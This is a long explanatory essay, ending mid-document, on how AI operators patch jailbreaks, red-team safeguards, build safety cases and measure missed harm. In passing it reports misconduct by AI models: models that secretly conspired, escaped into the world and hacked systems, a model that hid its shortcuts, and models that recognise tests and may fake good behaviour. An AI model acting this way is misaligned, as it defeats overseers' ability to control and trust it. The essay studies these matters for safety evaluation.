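An incident involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, suggests that the system prompt is not the safest part of a model's setup to change, even though it is the one part that anyone can read.

Late on July 7, 2025, xAI updated software behind the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally restored old instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler."

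The instruction to suit replies to the conversation is usually good writing advice, but it applied to every post Grok answered and apparently outweighed whatever the model had learned about hateful speech. xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying model. That is only partly reassuring, because it means the model's good behavior depended on nobody making a mistake like this in its instructions.

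The Grok update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at about three in the afternoon, at least three hours later. Grok's replies were public, so anyone could see the problem. The same fault in a private chatbot might have lasted much longer.

xAI deleted the old code, reorganized the system and published the new system prompt. Within about a week, it had to patch Grok's instructions again. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted two of the additions. One required Grok's answers to come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The other warned it not to trust the web or X about its own identity, because Grok had been giving its surname as Hitler. It had apparently found accounts of its earlier behavior online. xAI had removed the faulty instructions,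 but by then the failure was part of what the model could look up.

This was at least the third change to Grok's instructions to go wrong that year. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an unapproved change in February briefly made Grok block results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. After another unauthorized change in May, xAI promised constant monitoring and tighter control over who could edit the prompt. In July the old instructions came back through a software update, which the controls on employees' edits may not have covered.

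### Learning from a few attacks

If nobody can make a model withstand every attack, an operator can still try to learn quickly from the attacks that succeed. Peng and colleagues tested this approach in 2024, noting that outsiders had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defenses within hours of release.

The researchers gave each defense a few successful examples of six known strategies for getting past safeguards. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at various harmful requests. The defenses learned from these imitations along with harmless messages. The researchers measured how often new attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Some of these attacks used the original strategies, and others used altered versions, as an attacker might after a patch.

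The five defenses correspond roughly to the quicker kinds of patch. One used a language model to write text patterns to block, much like a list of blocked terms. Another added a passage of text to each user's message before the main model received it. The other three checked incoming messages with a classifier. The researchers retrained one classifier, gave another examples of similar known attacks, and built the third from scratch in a much simpler form.

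Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of altered ones by 93.6%. The text patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed. Without the imitations, 12% of all attacks got past the retrained classifier, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

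Even a small remaining success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If an attack still works 2% of the time after a patch, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. The patch is therefore much more useful to an operator that also detects repeated attempts.

All five defenses made the system refuse more harmless requests. The retrained classifier caused the smallest increase, and the researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals at their original rate. The real increases could be larger, because the harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that software had already filtered for inappropriate content. The filter may have removed messages such as a nurse's question about overdoses, which a patch is especially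 likely to block by mistake. The researchers also suspect that the classifier did well partly because its training had adapted it to WildChat.

The experiment assumed that the operator could detect a successful jailbreak after the answer had gone out. Anthropic has since deployed slower classifiers for this purpose. Its 2026 patch to Fable 5 followed much the same sequence as the experiment, from an outside report to a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time, close to the 2024 result for familiar attacks. The 2024 results suggest that altered versions of the technique would succeed more often. The new classifier also interrupted routine coding more often, so a patch can disrupt harmless use more noticeably in a real product than it did on WildChat.

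### Changing the rule

Some patches change what the model is supposed to refuse. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT would say about past mass attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reported that ChatGPT would refuse to piece together how an attack unfolded, explain what weapons the attacker had and where they came from, or compare in detail how much damage different attacks did. The limits cover details available elsewhere online and apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking." People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognize warning signs.

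There is a good argument for ignoring the user's stated reason. A chatbot can't check that someone is a historian, so an exception for historians would also help an attacker who claims to be one. The limits still serve a purpose even though the details are already online, because a chatbot can collect scattered details into a single account, answer follow-up questions and compare attacks for someone who has begun to admire them.

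But the limits also affect many people with good reasons to ask. Legislators debating background checks need to know how earlier attackers got their guns. A school reviewing its locks and drills might want a minute-by-minute account of what failed elsewhere, and a criminologist may need to compare death tolls to judge whether a law worked. Some bereaved parents want to know exactly what happened. In April, OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to distinguish historical, political and fictional discussion of violence from dangerous discussion. The October limits on these details now apply to both.

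A narrower rule could restrict only users whose recent chats contain warning signs. That would spare most researchers, but a dangerous user who asks careful questions from a new account might show none. The broad rule makes the most sense if OpenAI doubts it can detect dangerous users well enough, and Bot Mutiny quotes the company as still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably."

It may be hard to judge whether the limits do more good than harm. OpenAI said the limits would begin to take effect within weeks but gave no dates. The company has promised data in its first safety report, due in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it committed to no particular metrics, not even the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. It would be useful to know how many of the blocked requests came from users with no other sign of violent intent. Complaints won't show this, because a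 researcher who gets a vague answer will probably look elsewhere instead of complaining.

### The dispute over learning after release

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major model launches and helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports his argument that AI companies needed safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures,"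 and that the scale of these failures is growing as systems become more capable.

If an operator discovers some faults only when they cause trouble, and each new model brings new faults, then trouble is almost by definition guaranteed to recur. That alone isn't enough reason to reject the approach, because testing before release misses faults too. The argument is much stronger if Robinson is also right that the failures are getting bigger.

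In its 2022 review of GPT-3, OpenAI argued for gradual deployment, writing that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from real use than it could have from research alone. It had started with small groups of users, studied pilots of risky applications before expanding them, and limited how much customers could generate. OpenAI did not recommend this approach for every system, and acknowledged in a footnote that some models will benefit more than others from study before release.

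In 2025, OpenAI described human-level AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This works only if the next system fails in similar ways. If it can suddenly do something its predecessor couldn't, experience with the predecessor may not reveal the danger.

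Miles Brundage, first author of the 2022 review, criticized the later version after leaving the company. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that it subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection concerns the burden of proof. One can accept that live use teaches a great deal and still expect a company to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

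*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes Robinson's alternative as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake can't lead to disaster. Nuclear operators and airlines do learn from failures, by investigating accidents and collecting reports of near misses, but they also try hard to ensure that the first mistake is survivable. The comparison therefore supports adding layers of protection more than it supports giving up trial and error altogether.

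OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That same week, it had shelved the launch of an Astra model that failed its own safety tests. But holding a model back doesn't prevent it from doing harm during testing. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) describes OpenAI models that secretly conspired with one another, got out into the real world and hacked real systems. OpenAI slowed its work on its most advanced models. Bot Mutiny reports that it has also had to search 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

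### When patching is enough

Whether it is reasonable to release a system and patch it later depends on the likely failures. The harm that occurs before a patch takes effect is roughly

harm before the patch = n × h × (t₁ + t₂),

where n is the number of failures per day, h the average harm from each, t₁ the number of days before the operator notices and t₂ the number of days it then takes to fix the problem.

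A shop's chatbot might misquote the refund policy 200 times a day, costing customers $20 each time. If the shop notices after two days and fixes the problem a day later, customers lose $12,000, which the shop can pay back. Months of extra testing to prevent this would make little sense. But if a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic, the first failure may do nearly all the harm, and a patch the next morning won't help anyone who is already infected. Robinson's objection is decisive in cases like this.

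Peng and colleagues likewise warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer can directly cause serious harm. They expect it to work better when misuse requires a long series of exchanges. It also helps if people tend to test a new jailbreak on something minor, such as a swear word, before using it for something dangerous, because the operator then has a chance to notice it.

Some failures can go unnoticed much longer than others, even within one product. Users spotted GPT-4o's absurd flattery within two days, but OpenAI took far longer to recognize that ChatGPT was encouraging delusions. Restoring an older model could stop some of the flattery, but it couldn't undo the harm to a person who had already stopped taking medication.

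The best argument for gradual release is that starting with a small group of users reduces the number of conversations in which a failure could occur. It also makes rare failures harder to find. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a preview with 10,000 conversations a day has only about a 13% chance of producing it in two weeks. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times on the first day of full release. A small release is an easy way to find common faults, but the operator has to search deliberately for rare and severe ones before full release.

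## Testing before release whether safeguards are sufficient

An operator has to attack its own system to find rare and severe faults before a full release. It uses a red team, a group of people or programs that try to defeat the safeguards on the operator's behalf. A good red team nearly always finds weaknesses, so the operator also has to decide how much weakness it can accept.

Safeguards are sufficient if the risk that remains with them in place is below a stated level, so a claim of sufficiency has to specify a harm, an attacker and a threshold. For example, people can gather evidence about whether a chatbot's help to novices with less than $30,000 will add fewer than one expected death from biological attacks over a year, but they can't test the bare statement that the chatbot is safe. The same safeguards might be sufficient against those novices and useless against a government laboratory.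 They might also stop being sufficient when the operator uses them with a more capable model.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an operator's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get a dangerous answer. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will probably still succeed at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose each blocked attempt also has a 10% chance of ending in a ban. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success and a 9.9% chance of a ban, and otherwise the attacker can try again. The chance of succeeding before being banned is

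0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%.

Without bans, the operator would have to block about 99.9% of attempts to keep an attacker who makes 100 attempts to the same 9% chance of succeeding. But bans work less well against someone with spare accounts. An attacker who uses five accounts in turn has a 1 − (1 − 0.092)⁵, or about 38%, chance of succeeding.

These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever came before, that the chance of a ban never changes, and that the operator can't connect the five accounts. Real attackers learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. Even if the average is 99%, one method may work every time. Someone who has bought that method gets the answer on the first attempt, with no blocked attempts to trigger a ban.

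The assumptions can be wrong in ways that help the operator. Ten blocked attempts from one account are stronger grounds for a ban than one, and a shared payment card may link several accounts. An attacker also gains little from repeating a request that has already failed.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many answers the project needs. If it needs five and the attacker has to get lucky separately for each, the chance of getting all five from one account is about one in 150,000. A universal jailbreak that gets the first answer also gets the other four, so the chance stays at 9%. Tests for severe misuse therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

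### What test scores measure

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are useful for comparing models, but they can't show how many real attackers will succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that they leave out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. Attacker programs wrote the fixed set of test prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker program it had not used to generate training data, to check that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks.

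Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to the repeated-attempts example. The attacker gets n attempts and can adjust its approach as the model replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Large improvements and large remaining risks can both be hard to see in scores near 100%. OpenAI also tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell to about one-eighteenth of what it had been. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 independent attacks would still have an 88% chance of obeying at least one.

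For harms that arise in ordinary use, an operator can estimate more directly how often a model's replies will break policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new final replies in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, and software checked them for violations. The simulation predicted that about 0.0086% of replies would break the harassment policy. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 the same way, the typical estimate differed from the rate in real traffic by a factor of 1.2.

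These rates are much more informative than a score on deliberately difficult prompts, because they are based on real conversations. But the simulation replaces only the last reply, so it can't show how a conversation would have gone if the user had been talking to the new model all along. It also reveals little about people who will work for weeks to defeat the new model's safeguards.

### A safety case, step by step

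A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The attacker in this example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

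The developer starts by measuring how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make. Red-team members then try to get the answers, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer can then plot a curve for each member, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

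Bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. A second red team works out how much time to add by looking for ways to open new accounts despite the developer's identity checks. Experts adjust this estimate for illegal methods, which the testers can't try.

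The next step turns effort into risk. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm done by a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk the model adds.

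Safeguards reduce this risk by slowing attackers down. If a novice makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, so

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without them.

The attacker eventually reaches the same chance of success, but some attackers will have given up by then.

In an invented example, ten novices a year each need 60 answers from a model to attempt an attack, and they make three requests a day. Without safeguards, this would take 20 days, and half of them would persist that long. Evading the safeguards adds 100 days, and only 4% would persist for all 120. Anyone who gets all 60 answers has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack, so the safeguards reduce the expected number of attacks from 0.5 to 0.04 per year. If the same people would carry out 0.01 attacks per year without the model, the model adds 0.03. At 1,000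 deaths per attack, that is 30 expected deaths per year. The safeguards prevent 92% of the attacks expected without them, but they would still be insufficient if the threshold were ten expected deaths per year.

The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The last part of the safety case covers the period after release, when the red team keeps working and can look for jailbreaks online or even buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. If the estimate shows that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

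Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly appeared and made all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices needed time to carry out their projects. They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and a month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days.

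The red team's results determine only how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' patience and the harm from an attack, and their judgement also supports many of the argument's other premises. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model.

The calculation assumes the same number of attempts with and without the model. This assumption seems especially doubtful, because a chatbot that makes an attack look feasible might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. The developer could allow for this with a higher estimate of a, but it would have little evidence about how much higher.

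### Other frameworks for judging sufficiency

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's approach, which uses tests of dangerous capabilities to determine whether a model needs safeguards and red teaming to determine whether those safeguards are sufficient. A developer can therefore argue either that the model is unable to cause the harm or that its safeguards have withstood a serious attack.

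The second argument, in its basic form, is that if the company's own testers can't misuse the system, outsiders won't be able to either. Shah and colleagues call this naive because a real attacker may try much harder. They compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser thresholds. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups don't share blind spots.

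This makes the test harder to pass, but it doesn't produce an estimate of harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that current red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that connecting this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues try to make that connection with their calculation.

Britain's AI Security Institute published a more general procedure, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. It recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all of this is sufficient. The description should cover measures that act on requests, measures that keep attackers off the system, and measures that maintain the safeguards over time. The institute wants outsiders to gather some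 of the evidence or check the developer's own.

The procedure can be used for many kinds of harm, but it leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute later helped write the example safety case partly to fill this gap. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers can make release decisions more transparently if they can set thresholds on measurements of their safeguards.

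### What the laboratories report

Clymer and colleagues note that Anthropic had recently activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for its latest model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did so in May 2025 as a precaution, before establishing that the model was dangerous enough to require them. The deployment safeguards were aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This scope fits the definition of sufficiency well, because testers can attack a specific set of requests and experts can judge how much the answers would help. But a favorable finding applies only to those weapons, not to fraud or self-harm.

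OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, follows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The company rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. Its experts mapped the steps between a request and a severe harm, and OpenAI placed safeguards along the whole chain so that an attacker who completed one step would still face safeguards at later ones. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, fix it and test again.

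GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI admits that this can inconvenience harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It says its safeguards are enough "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks." Outsiders can judge this claim only if they know which attackers the company has in mind and how much risk it considers acceptable.

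For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI put more work into making the model itself resist misuse. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI's systems flag as potentially high-risk. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked.

A newer model can have weaker safeguards than its predecessor. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and Mowshowitz (2026), who regularly writes about system cards, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. A company that had relied on the September tests to clear the November models would have missed this decline. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models would refuse in high-risk areas. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting the problem plainly but said that the adjustment only partly solved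 it.

Google has published unflattering results too. Its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon described the accidental penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Such reports are more credible than ones that contain only good news, but the company still chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

### Expert effort as a measure

The time an expert needs to defeat a system's safeguards is easier to interpret than a refusal rate. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) described an improvement of about the same size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute's red team, which Davies leads, had broken the safeguards of every system it tested.

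The team needed about 5 hours to get help with a narrow category of biological misuse from one model, but only about 10 minutes to get the same model to help with other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't much more resistant, and Davies attributes the improvements to the effort and money companies spend on safeguards. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer, or that good protection against biological misuse extends to other harms.

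The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) gives the institute's newest figure, reporting that the team had recently defeated the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The chatbot then gave the testers hacking advice.

Six hours is very little time for someone who plans to spend months on an attack. But the testers are among the best in the world, so a novice might need far longer or never succeed. The testers may also have had help that an attacker wouldn't. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. Testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and have some protections switched off. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers this kind of advantage, which makes the resulting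 times a cautious estimate for attackers who lack it.

In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. But the novice in the example safety case may have almost $30,000, so this result leaves more than half of that budget untested.

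Time and money both measure the effort of the first person to get past the safeguards, not of those who copy the method. Automation can also reduce the skilled work an attack requires. AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a February 2026 post about an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a technique exists, an earlier estimate of expert hours may be far too high. Estimates of effort should therefore be dated, and the operator has to measure again when attackers' tools improve.

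### Red teams and real attackers

A safety case for misuse depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring skilled contractors, paying them a bonus for breaking the safeguards and replacing those who do much worse than the rest. The testers shouldn't own shares in the company, since finding a serious flaw might delay a profitable release.

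Their version of the premise requires testers to be better on average than individual novices, but that may not be enough. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and each attacker, being less skilled, has a 0.1% chance. A team of 20 testers has about an 18% chance of finding one. If 10,000 people try after release, at least one will almost certainly find one and may publish it. Continuing the tests after release helps because the red team can look for what outsiders have found.

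Testing is easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. In one format that Clymer and colleagues describe, testers can submit an answer every five minutes and learn how good it is, with no penalty for mistakes. In a real attack, a novice who follows a wrong instruction might discover the error only after weeks of work. But testers can't, for example, steal someone's identity to open an account, and a team that works mostly in English may miss weaknesses in other languages.

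The model also has to behave in tests as it would in real use. Clymer and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to fake good behavior in a way that mattered for these tests, partly because models at the time didn't seem able to do it reliably. That argument has become weaker. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, which already recognized many. A model that refuses more often when a prompt looks like a test would make its safeguards look stronger than they are, even if it were not trying to help an attacker.

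### Layers that fail together

An attacker has to get past several safeguards in OpenAI's chain, but how much protection this gives depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If each layer still misses 10% overall but 5% of attacks use a disguise that defeats all three, about 5% get through, roughly 50 times as many.

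Layers of safeguards often share weaknesses because they were trained on the same examples or depend on the same interpretation of a request. Even the errors of Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier were only partly independent.

Bans are especially dependent on the other layers. In the repeated-attempts example, only blocked attempts can lead to a ban, so a request that the classifier misses is likely to be answered without giving any reason to ban the user. Testers who measure the classifier and the bans separately could overestimate their combined effect unless some of them also attack the complete system.

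Switching layers off is also useful, as in the institute's work with OpenAI. If a jailbreak works only when one particular classifier is off, the operator learns that no other layer stops it.

### Who sets the threshold

The company that wants to release a model usually decides how much risk is acceptable, chooses the experts and interprets the results. This can bias the outcome even if everyone is honest. In the invented example with 30 expected deaths and a threshold of ten, the company could improve its safeguards, or it could ask the experts to reconsider whether ten novices per year would try. If they settled on three, the estimate would fall to nine deaths and the model would pass with the same safeguards.

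A company can make this harder by fixing the threshold and the experts' estimates before it sees the red team's results. The AI Security Institute also recommends sharing the full justification with outside reviewers, and sees value in publishing a version with sensitive details removed. Outside review helps most if the reviewers can delay a release and don't depend on the company for future work.

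In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI proposes a shared minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that leading developers already use. A company couldn't easily argue that these measures are impractical when its competitors have adopted them. However, common practice is a poor guide to acceptable risk. If every company's safeguards are too weak for the next generation of models, a company could meet the standard and still be dangerous.

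The benefits of releasing a model also complicate the decision. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and argues that broad access will let defenders repair systems before attackers can exploit them. This is a good reason to tolerate some risk, but the company should state the benefit separately from the expected harm. If it reports only that the benefits are greater, nobody else can see how much harm it has decided to accept.

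Governments may also judge the same evidence differently from developers. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that gave limited help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had considered the safeguards good enough for release.

### When testers find nothing

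A clean test is good evidence only if the testers would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a universal jailbreak exists. If the red team would find an existing one half the time, a clean test lowers that chance only to about 82%:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

If the team would find an existing jailbreak 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 31%. Knowing how many hours or chips a company used in the search isn't enough to tell which case applies, because a team can spend a long time looking in the wrong places.

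The starting figure should be high for current models because the institute's red team had broken every system it tested. For example, OpenAI had searched GPT-5.6 Sol intensively for weaknesses before release, and the model withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, but AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's result can still be correct, since it covered only the attacks its testers tried and costs below $14,000.

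The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. OpenAI added a similar warning to its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra a few days after publishing them, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

When a red team finds no flaws in a system's safeguards, the developer can estimate how strong that evidence is by testing the red team. The developer could secretly weaken several safeguards in a test copy of the system and see how many of the weaknesses the team finds. If the team finds only two of ten, its failure to find a real flaw is weak evidence that the safeguards are sound. Even a team that finds all ten might miss a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

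## Evidence from live use and outside testers

Real users will eventually run into kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant for a test, but the operator may not hear about them, because a harmful conversation can end without a flag, a complaint or a bad rating. An operator that counts only the cases it caught may therefore believe its safeguards work much better than they do.

### Measuring what moderation misses

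Once a model is live, an operator can try to measure how much harm its classifiers miss, how long misuse lasts before someone stops it, how many banned users return and how many bans were mistakes. Tests before release cannot measure these things because they depend on what real users do.

The most direct way to measure missed harm is to read a random sample of the conversations that nothing flagged. Take an invented service whose reviewers confirm 9,000 harmful conversations in a month, while another 100 million conversations go unflagged. The operator reads 100,000 of the unflagged ones and finds three that are harmful. Each conversation in the sample stands for 1,000, so the best estimate is that moderation missed 3,000 harmful conversations, and

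recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 3,000) = 75%.

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the number missed could be from about 600 to 8,800, which puts recall between 51% and 94%. A sample of a million conversations would contain about 30 harmful ones and narrow the range for recall to between 68% and 82%.

Getting that precision would invade many users' privacy. Staff would read more than 33,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and none of those users would have given the operator any reason to look. The operator can at least remove names and account details first, because the reader is estimating a rate and not judging a person. That is harder to do in ordinary review. But a reader who finds someone planning suicide that night will want to help, so the operator would need a way for a second team to identify the account in an emergency.

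The operator can read fewer conversations by concentrating on suspicious ones. It could read one in 100 of the million highest-scoring unflagged conversations and one in 10,000 of the rest, about 20,000 in total, then weight the results accordingly. However, even if the 9,900 from the low-scoring group were all harmless, that group could still contain up to 30,000 harmful conversations. The operator would therefore learn less about harms the classifier can't recognize, which are the main reason to sample at random.

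Random samples matter more than the other measures because the others start from cases the operator already knows about. For example, an operator can average the days between each fraudster's first harmful message and their ban, but that average leaves out fraudsters it never catches. If it catches 80 fraudsters after two days each and misses 20, the average is two days. If better software then catches the other 20 after 300 days, the average rises to about 62 days, even though detection has improved.

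Returning users pose a similar problem. OpenAI did not count Jesse Van Rootselaar as a returning user until her name became public. An operator can estimate how many it has missed by comparing two independent methods of recognizing them. If payment details identify 200 returning users, device records identify 150, and 60 people appear on both lists, the estimated total is

200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

The two lists together contain 290 people, so about 210 were missed. The true number missed is probably higher, because someone careless enough to reuse a payment card may also reuse a phone.

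The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many bans were mistaken. If 500 of 10,000 banned users appeal and 100 of them get their accounts back, the operator has reversed a fifth of the appealed bans but only 1% of all bans. Many wrongly banned users may open another account instead of appealing. A low success rate could also mean that appeal reviewers rarely overrule their colleagues. Having a second reviewer judge a random sample of bans, without seeing the first decision, would give a better estimate.

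### What published counts can show

The 126,597 child-safety reports that OpenAI made in the first half of 2026 are a count of what it found. The number of such reports is roughly

reports = users × violations per user × share detected.

In the invented figures below, reports double from 60,000 to 120,000 for three different reasons.

| | Users | Violations per million users | Share detected | Reports |
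|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 million | 300 | 40% | 60,000 |
| More users | 1 billion | 300 | 40% | 120,000 |
| More abuse | 500 million | 600 | 40% | 120,000 |
| Better detection | 500 million | 300 | 80% | 120,000 |

The published total of detected abuse could rise because there are more users, because detection has improved, or because abuse has become more common. Dividing by the number of users would account for the first explanation. Distinguishing better detection, which would be good news, from more abuse, which would be bad, requires an independent estimate of the share of abuse detected.

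It's also unclear exactly what each report represents. OpenAI lists 126,226 pieces of content for the same period, slightly fewer than the number of reports. Either some reports had no file attached or the company counted repeated files only once. One user may also account for many reports.

A fall in the next count would be just as ambiguous. In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings and temporary pauses to ChatGPT to interrupt this kind of abuse, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Fewer reports in 2027 might mean that the warnings had deterred people, abusers had moved to another service, or a classifier had stopped working.

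OpenAI's threat reports describe networks of accounts the company has shut down. The case studies help other companies recognize the same tactics. The number of networks is a weak measure of performance, because a network might have three accounts or three thousand, and a higher count may only mean that OpenAI has hired more investigators.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more useful figures, and OpenAI has published reports under it for 2024 and 2025. Companies must disclose the content they restrict on their own initiative and the accuracy of their automated tools. Online platforms must also disclose users' complaints and how many decisions they reversed. Reversals help show how often enforcement is mistaken, and OpenAI's totals for child safety and government requests include no comparable figure. Accuracy is less informative when harm is rare. If one user in a million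 is dangerous, a tool that never flags anyone is 99.9999% accurate. The act was also written mainly for services that carry or store what people post, so its categories fit shared chats and forum posts better than private conversations with a chatbot.

### What the Community Safety Report would need

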